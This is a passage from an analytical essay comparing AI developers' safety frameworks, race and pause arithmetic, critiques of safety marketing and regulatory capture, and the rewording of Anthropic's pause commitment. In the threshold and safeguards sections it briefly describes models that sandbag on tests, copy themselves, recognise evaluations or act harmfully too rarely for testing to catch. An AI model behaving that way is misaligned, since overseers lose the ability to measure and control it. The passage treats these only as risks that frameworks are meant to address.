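The result about information has held up less well, which matters because rivals can learn something about a company's progress from its safety frameworks and risk reports. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) cites later work in which making capabilities public lowers the risk, except in very fierce races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Fudenberg and Koh likewise found that two firms find it harder to hold each other to a slower pace when they can hide their progress, since a firm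 that cheats can build a big lead before its rival notices. Openness is more useful than the 2013 model implies because real companies can respond to one another, while Armstrong's teams choose a safety level once.

Economists also disagree about whether fear of a shared disaster restrains competitors. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors race however large the catastrophe would be, because it would hit them whoever caused it and so doesn't affect their choice between moving first and waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, disaster ends both firms' profits, and the danger grows as capability outruns safety. Racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. In between, either can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do, so a believable promise to slow down could help.

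### Would a pause make the world safer?

The case for staying at the frontier also depends on what rivals would do if a careful company stopped. Suppose that such a company is in the lead and is considering a pause. Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe if it continues, *b* the risk if it pauses and a less careful rival takes the lead, and *c* the risk if it pauses and the rival slows down too. Let *q* be the chance that its pause makes the rival slow. Continuing is safer only if

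a < (1 − q)b + qc

In an example with invented numbers, the risk is 2% if the company continues (*a*), 5% if it pauses and its rival does not (*b*), and 1% if both pause (*c*). The risk from pausing is then 5% minus four percentage points times *q*, the probability that the rival follows. Pausing is riskier than continuing when *q* is below 75%. The company should therefore continue if the rival is 50% likely to follow, since pausing carries a 3% risk, but stop if the rival is 90% likely to follow, since the risk falls to 1.4%.

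So the argument can work without assuming that rivals would never respond, but it depends heavily on the rival being more dangerous than the company. If a rival's lead carried a risk of 3% instead of 5%, the cut-off would fall from 75% to 50%. If the rival were just as careful as the company, a pause could only help.

The biggest omission is that continuing may speed up rivals. A company that releases a better model shows competitors what is possible and gives their investors a reason to spend more. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If the acceleration added 1.5 percentage points to the risk of continuing, *a* would be 3.5%, and continuing would be safer only if *q* were below 37.5%. *a* also has to include the danger from rivals' models as well as the company's own, because rivals are still building theirs while the company continues.

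The calculation also starts on the day of the decision, when the race is already under way, so it leaves out whatever the company did in earlier years to speed it up.

Some omissions help the company's case, such as the possibility that rivals may slow down only a little. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on how much computing power the companies put into research lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%. When only one company follows the rule, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets part of the benefit. These figures illustrate a scenario and do not estimate the real risk. In the pause calculation,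 if a partial slowdown reduced the risk only to 3%, continuing at 2% would be safer however likely the slowdown was.

Announcing a pause can also backfire. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) shows how a warning about a dangerous capability can reveal a company's progress to a competitor and so encourage that competitor to hurry. In Ding's model, voluntary warnings still lower the risk of an accident on balance if the company gives them only to prevent the accident, but outside rewards for warning can undo that benefit.

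The value of *q* can change too, depending on how long the pause is, whether rivals can check it and whether the company offers them terms. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China, and then seek an international deal. Lifland would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose the benefits of AI. The two writers disagree about both *q* and *b*, since Lifland doubts that the United States is far enough ahead of China to make AI safe by slowing down unilaterally.

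Finally, the company chooses the numbers itself, and it has a financial interest in a low *a* and a high *b*. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough. If each company considers itself the careful one, each can do this calculation correctly with its own numbers and keep building, and the result is the race that both say they want to avoid.

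### Safety as marketing

Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by stressing their dangers, as Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported in June. Days after filing confidentially to sell shares, the company had suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided its peers agreed.

Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The warning reveals less about the company's motives than the emphasis it received, because companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk before they sell shares. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, closely read the relevant parts of the filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded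 that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Playing down the danger to investors is some evidence that the company's warnings are not mainly a sales pitch, but it also fits a company that tells each audience what it wants to hear.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic said on 30 November it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading can't show why people bought, but it suggests that promising to go slower can raise a company's share price. If so, such promises are weaker evidence that a company is making a sacrifice than they seem.

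The most prominent attack came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading in a sale that raised more than $81 billion. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It says that Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", has quietly weakened its pledges and has lobbied for self-serving regulation, and it concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". By 24 November it had more than 1,000 signatories, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

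Hendrycks, who runs the Center, had also signed the Statement. Other signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, several Fields medallists, leaders of groups that want AI development paused, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants it to go as fast as possible. The signatories agree about Anthropic but clearly disagree about what it should do instead. Some, including Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, have AI businesses.

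The hardest criticism to answer is that Anthropic warns about AI while racing to build it. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as presenting AI that builds better AI as the core business plan, without which Anthropic will lose to its rivals. When Nolan put similar criticisms to the company, a spokesperson replied that Anthropic had sought to show "that it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially". City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company had earlier answered Coxon's accusation that it was "gambling with our lives" by saying it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks. Both replies describe how carefully Anthropic races, but the signatories object to the racing itself. Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026) quotes Hendrycks attacking the frontier argument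 directly, with a warning about a company "that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

The Center cited Anthropic's pause promise, which the company dropped in February, as an example of a weakened pledge. Amodei had already defended the change in an October reply to Calvin, saying it was necessary for flexibility. The word "quietly" is unfair here, since Anthropic announced the new policy in a long public post and explained why it thought the old one had become unworkable.

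As for whether the safety promises are branding, Amodei's reply to Calvin lists decisions that lost Anthropic money or political favour, including strict biological safeguards, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz agrees that these were sacrifices, but thinks that other considerations forced the company to make several of them. A company that believed in the danger would be expected to make such sacrifices, and they are much better evidence of that belief than anything in a prospectus.

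### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. A large developer might support expensive safety rules that only large developers can afford. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025. Market Briefs, an investment newsletter, called the charge "particularly loaded".

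Amodei (2025) answered that month, without naming Sacks, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that harming start-ups made no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. Anthropic had also proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million. In a later exchange with the investor Gavin Baker, described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?*, Amodei argued that well-designed rules could limit the power of frontier companies without hurting competition.

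The exemption is good evidence against the charge that Anthropic wanted to crush start-ups with paperwork. It doesn't rule out a subtler kind of regulatory capture, in which a company gets its existing practices written into law and so prevents stricter rules. Anthropic had published a safety framework in 2023, so SB 53 required less new work from it than it would have required from a large rival that had never written one. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed.

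A bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress, leaked in the autumn of 2026, gives critics stronger evidence. According to Calvin, it would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz found it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. Anthropic had openly preferred a single national standard since at least 2025, so its attempt to replace state laws was no surprise, but critics could reasonably ask why the federal replacement had to be hard for the government to use.

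In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed slowing it, and that the industry should not police itself at all. This objection applies even if Amodei is sincere. So far, the companies' joint response has been a White House safety accord, which six of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed in September 2026. Gan notes that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed, which fits the suspicion that promises forestall regulation.

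Amodei's November proposals fit that explanation less well. They would legally require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic has agreed to try only 14 days on its own. A company that only wanted its current practice made law would not ask for a wait several times longer, though the company in the lead also has the least to lose from a rule that holds every company back.

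## How to read a company's safety framework

Whatever the companies' motives, readers can judge their safety frameworks as texts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic use different names for similar things, but their frameworks share a basic structure. The company describes a level of dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and adds safeguards when a model reaches it. Six questions bring out the differences:

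1. Which harms does the framework cover?
2. What must a model be able to do before a duty begins?
3. How and when does the company test for that ability?
4. What safeguards must follow?
5. Who decides whether the safeguards are good enough?
6. What does the company publish?

Companies revise these documents often, so it helps to check the version first. Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since July, as current. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework reached version 3.1 in April 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, but the company was still judging models by it on 1 September 2026, the date of OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI is preparing a replacement. It said in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it needed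 a broader approach, and in September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that it was working on a framework for training runs. It does not seem to have published either by early December.

### The harms it covers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. An AI-assisted attack on hospital computers that killed 200 people and cost $5 billion would fall well short of this definition. OpenAI handles smaller harms through other policies, so a model can stay below every threshold in the framework and still be dangerous in more ordinary ways.

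OpenAI's framework tracks AI abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. For OpenAI to track an ability, the harm it could cause must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. Requiring harm to be measurable makes sense because nobody can apply a threshold they can't test. But dangers nobody can measure yet go on a secondary list, which OpenAI studies without taking on the same duties. That list includes nuclear weapons, models that can survive and copy themselves without human help, and models that deliberately do badly on tests.

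OpenAI also took persuasion out of the framework in 2025, on the grounds that it didn't meet the criteria. Google DeepMind went the other way five months later. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced a new level for models that could manipulate people on a large enough scale to cause severe harm. (The separate document that OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, does cover manipulation.)

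Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is about "catastrophic risk", a term the company uses in its plain meaning, without specifying a number of deaths. Its four thresholds cover help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research. None of them covers cyberattacks. Anthropic puts strong cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable, but the policy has no threshold that could be used to hold the company to them.

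### The ability that triggers a duty

OpenAI has two levels for each kind of ability. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and a model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented kind of danger. For biological and chemical weapons, a model is High if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) that enables them to create known threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the person could have done without the model, and OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline.

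OpenAI's use of a fixed baseline date is a strength. If it compared each model with the previous year's models, each one might add only a little help, and none would ever cross the threshold. Anthropic does something similar for new weapons, comparing its models with a world where the best AI available is from 2023.

The rest of the wording is looser. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety policies, points out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the wording doesn't specify how many novices the model has to enable. If a million people with the right background had access, the model might enable 100 of them or all of them. Even 100 more people able to make a biological weapon would be alarming, but two honest readers could disagree about whether the same test results showed that the model had crossed the line. Stein-Perlman also worries that the High level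 for cyberattacks depends on the model *automating* attacks, because AI could make human hackers far more effective well before that.

Thresholds for AI research are more precise, though they take some work to understand. At OpenAI's Critical level, a model can fully automate AI research. One sign would be gains as large as the step from its o1 model to o3 arriving in a fifth of the time that step took in 2024, for several months. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation.

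Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years of progress into one, which is a bigger jump than it sounds. Suppose that in a normal year compute grows threefold and training methods become three times as efficient, which together is like having nine times as much compute. Two normal years would give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, so a doubled rate would mean an 81-fold gain in a single year.

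In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold isn't met if AI only keeps progress at its old pace, even if that pace would have halved without AI's help and AI is therefore responsible for half of the progress. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may well just continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch progress that feeds on itself. That is defensible, but it lets a company come to depend heavily on AI to do its research, short of replacing its staff, without triggering anything.

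Google DeepMind's main thresholds are called critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. Version 3.1 of its framework added tracked capability levels in some areas to identify less extreme risks earlier. A threshold can still leave much to judgement. The manipulation level, for example, applies to models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, so someone has to decide what counts as a substantial change.

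### How and when the company tests

A good test measures what a determined attacker could get out of the model, rather than what an ordinary customer sees. OpenAI therefore aims to test a version that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps). Most tests are automated, but for stronger evidence the company can order "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help.

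OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better ways to use models after release. Stein-Perlman agrees but objects that the purpose of testing is to find an upper bound. A safety buffer would address this. If a duty began at a score of 70, and better techniques usually added ten points within a year, a careful company would act at 60. OpenAI's framework has no general buffer, though it does suggest using a conservative upper estimate for models that hide their abilities. Anthropic once had a fixed buffer but dropped it in 2024 because it didn't think the science was good enough to say how large the buffer should be. That is a fair objection to any particular number, but uncertainty about the size of a gap is normally a reason to leave more room.

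The timing of tests matters because companies use models internally before releasing them. OpenAI tests every frontier model before external deployment. It also tests agents used only internally if they substantially advance the frontier, and it tests a model partway through development if the company's forecasts suggest a severe risk. A model distilled from one below the High level ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to think its abilities have increased sharply.

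Under its policy, Anthropic publishes an analysis of its models' risks every three to six months, and an extra one when it releases a significantly more capable model. The policy has no fixed list of tests. If Anthropic determines that a model it uses only internally could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 30 days start from that determination, not from the model's first use, so the model could be in use for some time before outsiders read about it.

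### The safeguards that follow

OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the High level, and during development too for one that reaches the Critical level. The safeguards required at the High level depend on the danger. A model that could help with biological weapons needs protection against theft and misuse. A model with High cyber abilities also needs safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model itself acting harmfully, before large-scale use inside the company. A model that reaches High in self-improvement needs only protection against theft, though Stein-Perlman would tentatively add safeguards against misalignment.

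OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards would be enough for the Critical level. Its framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified them. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it designated its Astra model Critical in cybersecurity while version 2 was still in use.

The central requirement in OpenAI's framework is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company can show that users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them if they do, that only trustworthy people have access, or some combination of these. OpenAI is supposed to choose a measure of how well each safeguard works and a score it has to reach, but the framework gives none of those scores. Stein-Perlman finds this concerning because "sufficiently" low risk could mean any level of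 risk, so the standard commits the company to very little.

If a framework doesn't say how persistent an attacker the company has in mind, readers can't tell whether a filter's success rate is good enough. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts to get dangerous information. Someone who makes 200 independent attempts has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99^200) of getting through at least once. The filter might still be good enough if monitors banned that person after the fifth attempt.

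The evidence on misalignment is weaker still. OpenAI's examples include trying to provoke a model into misbehaving and checking how earlier models behaved in use. Stein-Perlman replies that a model trying to get around the safeguards could act harmfully too rarely for testing to catch. If it did so once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks would miss it about 90% of the time.

Anthropic's policy needs careful reading because it sets two standards. One column of its table gives the company's own plan for each threshold, and the next gives its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. The two differ most on automated research. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that nobody, even with a leading state's backing, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing their models. It thinks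 this would probably require security at about level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND. That level is meant to stop most standard operations by leading hacking organisations, but not the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Anthropic's own plan is to complete ambitious research projects on security, log all critical AI development work and search the logs for problems, assess its models' behaviour, and publish the findings. These are real tasks, but completing the security research would not necessarily enable Anthropic to stop the best-resourced attackers.

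Google DeepMind relies on safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments that a company has reduced a risk to a manageable level. It reviews one before an external launch if the model has reached a relevant critical level. It now also reviews one for large-scale internal use if the model has reached one of the advanced levels in AI research.

### Who decides

At OpenAI, a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and the safeguards, but it only makes recommendations. Management appoints its members for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks", and can do so without the group's participation. The board's safety committee can ask for reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

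Stein-Perlman expects OpenAI to do whatever its leaders want, because neither the group nor the board would successfully object. This prediction about how people will behave could be wrong. The framework's text supports a narrower claim, that nobody outside management has to agree before a model is released. The board can step in, but if it does nothing, the release goes ahead.

Anthropic's arrangement is similar. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make "the ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that Anthropic set up to keep the company to its public mission. The board and the trust have to approve a risk assessment only when a major part of the case for going ahead is that rivals' models pose much of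 the same risk. A second opinion is sensible there because that argument is so convenient for a company that wants to proceed. The trust also approves the choice of outside reviewers and can demand a review.

Management's discretion can also make a company stricter. In its policy, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even where no commitment requires it. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

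### What the company publishes

For major launches, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each tracked ability and its reasons for releasing the model. If the model is above the High level, OpenAI also promises to publish information about the safeguards. It can summarise or redact any of this, and it brings in outside testers only if it decides that a launch warrants them.

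Anthropic promises more, and its main publication is the Risk Report, in which it assesses the overall danger from its models and explains whether the benefits justify it. The August 2026 edition, *Risk Report* (2026), divides the company's case about misaligned models into eight claims and grades most of them in words. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed. If such misalignment did exist, it considers the catastrophic harm only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". These grades show readers which steps of the argument are weakest, so they are much more informative than "sufficiently minimize", though two people may read "somewhat likely" as different odds. The report also lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

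At least 200 employees see the full report, and the public gets a redacted version in which Anthropic must acknowledge each redaction. Anthropic must get an outside review if the trust asks for one. Otherwise, it must do so only if both a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the redactions are too heavy for readers to judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. About once a year, an outside firm also checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its judgements were right.

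Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it describes as public targets and not hard commitments. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways round its biological and chemical weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined by 1 January 2027, and the company had "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October. A goal with a date and a comparison is much easier to check than a promise of strong safeguards, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the roadmap and the Risk Reports for their transparency but notes that both still rely largely on self-reporting.

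### The frameworks side by side

| Question | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Known and new biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research |
| Thresholds | High and Critical | Critical levels, with tracked levels for lesser risks | Four described abilities |
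| Tests | Automated tests before release, deeper ones if needed | Early-warning tests, then an overall assessment | No fixed list; risk analysis every three to six months |
| Safeguards | Before release at High, during development at Critical | Safety case before launch, and before some internal use | A company plan, plus stronger advice for the industry |
| Final decision | Chief executive; board can reverse | The company, after reviewing its own safety case | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes board and trust |
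| Publication | Results and reasoning for major launches | Safety reports with some major models | Risk Reports and a roadmap |

Meta, Microsoft and xAI also published frameworks in 2025, which differ from the three above mainly in their thresholds. Meta started from particular disasters, such as a biological weapons attack, and set its highest threshold at a model that would *uniquely* enable one. A model might therefore stay below that threshold because a rival's model could already do the same thing. OpenAI's criteria for choosing which abilities to track drew partly on Meta's. Microsoft used general benchmarks to select models for closer testing, which covered weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. xAI set a numerical limit, which is rare, requiring its model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. A numerical limit is easy to check, but this one would allow almost five times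 as many failures as the filter in the example above.

### One threshold from test to release

Suppose OpenAI wants to sell access to a new model. Automated tests measure how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon, across five stages from the first idea to the release of the agent. The tests include practical matters such as fixing a laboratory process that has gone wrong. The model scores above the "indicative threshold", a level OpenAI set beforehand.

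Under the framework, the finding on whether a model has crossed the threshold is "informed by" results such as that score and also reflects "holistic judgment". Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold or ask for more research.

If the group finds that the model is High, OpenAI has to protect it from theft and add safeguards against misuse "before external deployment". This wording allows employees to use the model without the misuse safeguards until then. Staff then write a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways someone could use the model to cause severe harm, how well the safeguards block each one, how much risk remains, and any gaps in the evidence.

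The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and considers how much danger other companies' models already pose. It can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or recommend changes, which it tries to keep "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Management "can approve or reject" the recommendation. OpenAI then publishes its results and reasoning, redacting what it thinks necessary.

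The firmest commitment here is OpenAI's promise to "not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. But OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached the threshold, whether the safeguards are sufficient and whether to accept the remaining risk. It could therefore keep the promise and still release a model that most outside experts considered too dangerous. It would clearly break the promise only if it skipped a step, such as by releasing a High model without a Safeguards Report.

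Anthropic handles the same danger with a standing commitment. It applies to models that can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain *and deploy* such weapons, whereas OpenAI's threshold refers only to helping "create" them. For these models, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" a named set of protections, including filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers. This sets a minimum that a tester could in principle measure, which OpenAI's wording does not. But the minimum does not rise as attackers improve, and Anthropic does not guarantee that its protections will always be enough.

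### Why developers want room to change their minds

The developers' best argument for flexibility is that their specific commitments have often worked badly. Anthropic used to promise thorough tests every three months, and found that this pushed its staff to test often when they should have been improving the tests. Its most accurate tests changed so quickly that it was impractical to have the board approve them in advance. It came to see fixed lists of safeguards for future models as "overly rigid". It reworded its automated research threshold in both April and July 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company stuck with a bad threshold may delay a harmless model or, worse, release a dangerous one that falls below the threshold.

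Flexibility can also be defended as more honest. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, notes that the company could always revise its policy, but concedes that people easily got the impression it was committing itself irrevocably. GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, for a company to be open about its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow in practice. It also fears that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

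These arguments justify flexibility about methods better than flexibility about results. A developer can leave its choice of tests open and still state what its safeguards have to withstand. It can do this without giving a precise probability of disaster, which would probably be false precision. OpenAI makes a similar point when it calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" that is hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. For new biological weapons, Anthropic describes the attackers it has in mind as a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top universities. It could also promise that its filters would withstand such a team for a given number of weeks, and then let an outside team test them.

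## How to spot conditions, exceptions and rewritten promises

A developer that wants to be able to change its mind can word a promise loosely enough to do so without breaking it, or it can rewrite the promise later. Readers can spot both by comparing four parts of the promise in each version: the verb, the condition that starts the duty, the exceptions, and the rule for changing the document.

A company's choice of verb determines whether it can fall short without breaking its word. In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic says it *will* maintain or improve its protections against its models helping with known biological and chemical weapons. It says it *expects* to keep meeting the stricter standard that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic would therefore break a promise if it let those protections get worse, but not if it fell below the stricter standard, which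 it only predicted it would meet.

Outsiders can't hold a company to a strongly worded promise if only the company can tell when its condition is met. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe it is possible to build AI safely. "Would stop" is strong wording, but the condition is a change in the company's own beliefs, which outsiders can't observe. A company also has a strong incentive not to adopt a belief that would end its business.

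Exceptions often appear in footnotes and appendices. The most important here are competitor clauses, which let a developer change its safeguards because of what its rivals do.

How long a commitment lasts depends on the rules for changing it. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust but doesn't need its consent. The company must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it could announce that it was dropping a promise and act on the change the same day.

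A company's summary of its changes can leave out something important. On its public log, Anthropic described version 2.1, from March 2025, as minor updates that clarified some thresholds. In the changelog at the back of the policy, it also recorded that it was dropping a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. It thought the commitment added needless complexity. A redline, which marks every insertion and deletion, would make such changes easier to find, but the log has none for versions 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which include the two biggest rewrites.

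Small edits can also narrow a promise. Anthropic's security standard for dangerous models had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. On 14 May 2025, eight days before putting the standard into force, the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard therefore no longer covered a skilled employee who wanted to steal a model for private gain. Anthropic's reasoning, which may be right, was that misuse by large numbers of people was more likely to come from bypassing the filters than from theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway.

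### The pause commitment from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more dangerous models. If a model's abilities outpaced the safeguards for its level, Anthropic would stop scaling up or delay release until the safeguards caught up. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement from the same year, described the rules as ones the company was "unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps their most notable feature.

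The commitment had an exception for an "extreme emergency". GovAI quotes Anthropic's example, in which a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent unless it was stopped, and AI would help with the defence. An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards would not have qualified.

Version 2.0 followed in October 2024. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2024) presented it as more flexible but said the company was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. However, a footnote now contained a much wider exception. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed one of the company's thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" it, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

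Suppose a competitor plans to release a model in three months, without filters, that could help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic would have to keep its safeguards under the 2023 wording, because the competitor is careless but hardly a bad actor on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. Under the 2024 wording, Anthropic could start relaxing them immediately, based on its own forecast about the competitor.

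Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, still opened by calling it "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed that sentence in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, a change that readers who stopped at the executive summary would have missed.

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.0, October 2024 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
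|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | Commits to pause or delay | Commits not to train or deploy | Will delay, in two situations |
| Condition | Safeguards lag behind the model's abilities | Safeguards lag behind the model's abilities | The model could greatly speed up research, and either Anthropic has a clear lead or all its rivals have strong safeguards |
| Exception | Extreme emergency | A rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | None, but the condition already leaves out most cases |
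| If a careless rival is level with Anthropic | Anthropic must still pause | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic has no duty to delay |

### What replaced it

The two remaining promises to delay are in an appendix to version 3.0. The first applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make that argument themselves. Anthropic will then wait until it is at least as safe as they are.

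Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. In February, Anthropic measured this by whether a model could double the pace of AI progress. A model that could help design a new pathogen but couldn't speed up research that much would trigger neither promise. Anthropic has separate commitments about biological weapons, but GovAI points out that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it couldn't meet them.

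The word "all" also makes the condition harder to meet. If each of four rivals had an independent 80% chance of being able to show that its models were safe, the chance that all four could do so would be about 41% (0.8^4), and Anthropic would still need strong evidence about each one. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. That kind of uncertainty now leaves it free to go ahead, whereas in 2024 it would have kept safeguards in place because Anthropic needed a reason to lower them.

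GovAI describes this as a change in the baseline. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and might lower them if rivals had none. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do or if it is clearly ahead. If every developer copied the 2024 clause and began with strong safeguards, none would have grounds to be the first to lower them. If they all copied the 2026 version and began with weak ones, only a developer with a clear lead would have to improve first. But Anthropic also added a promise to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

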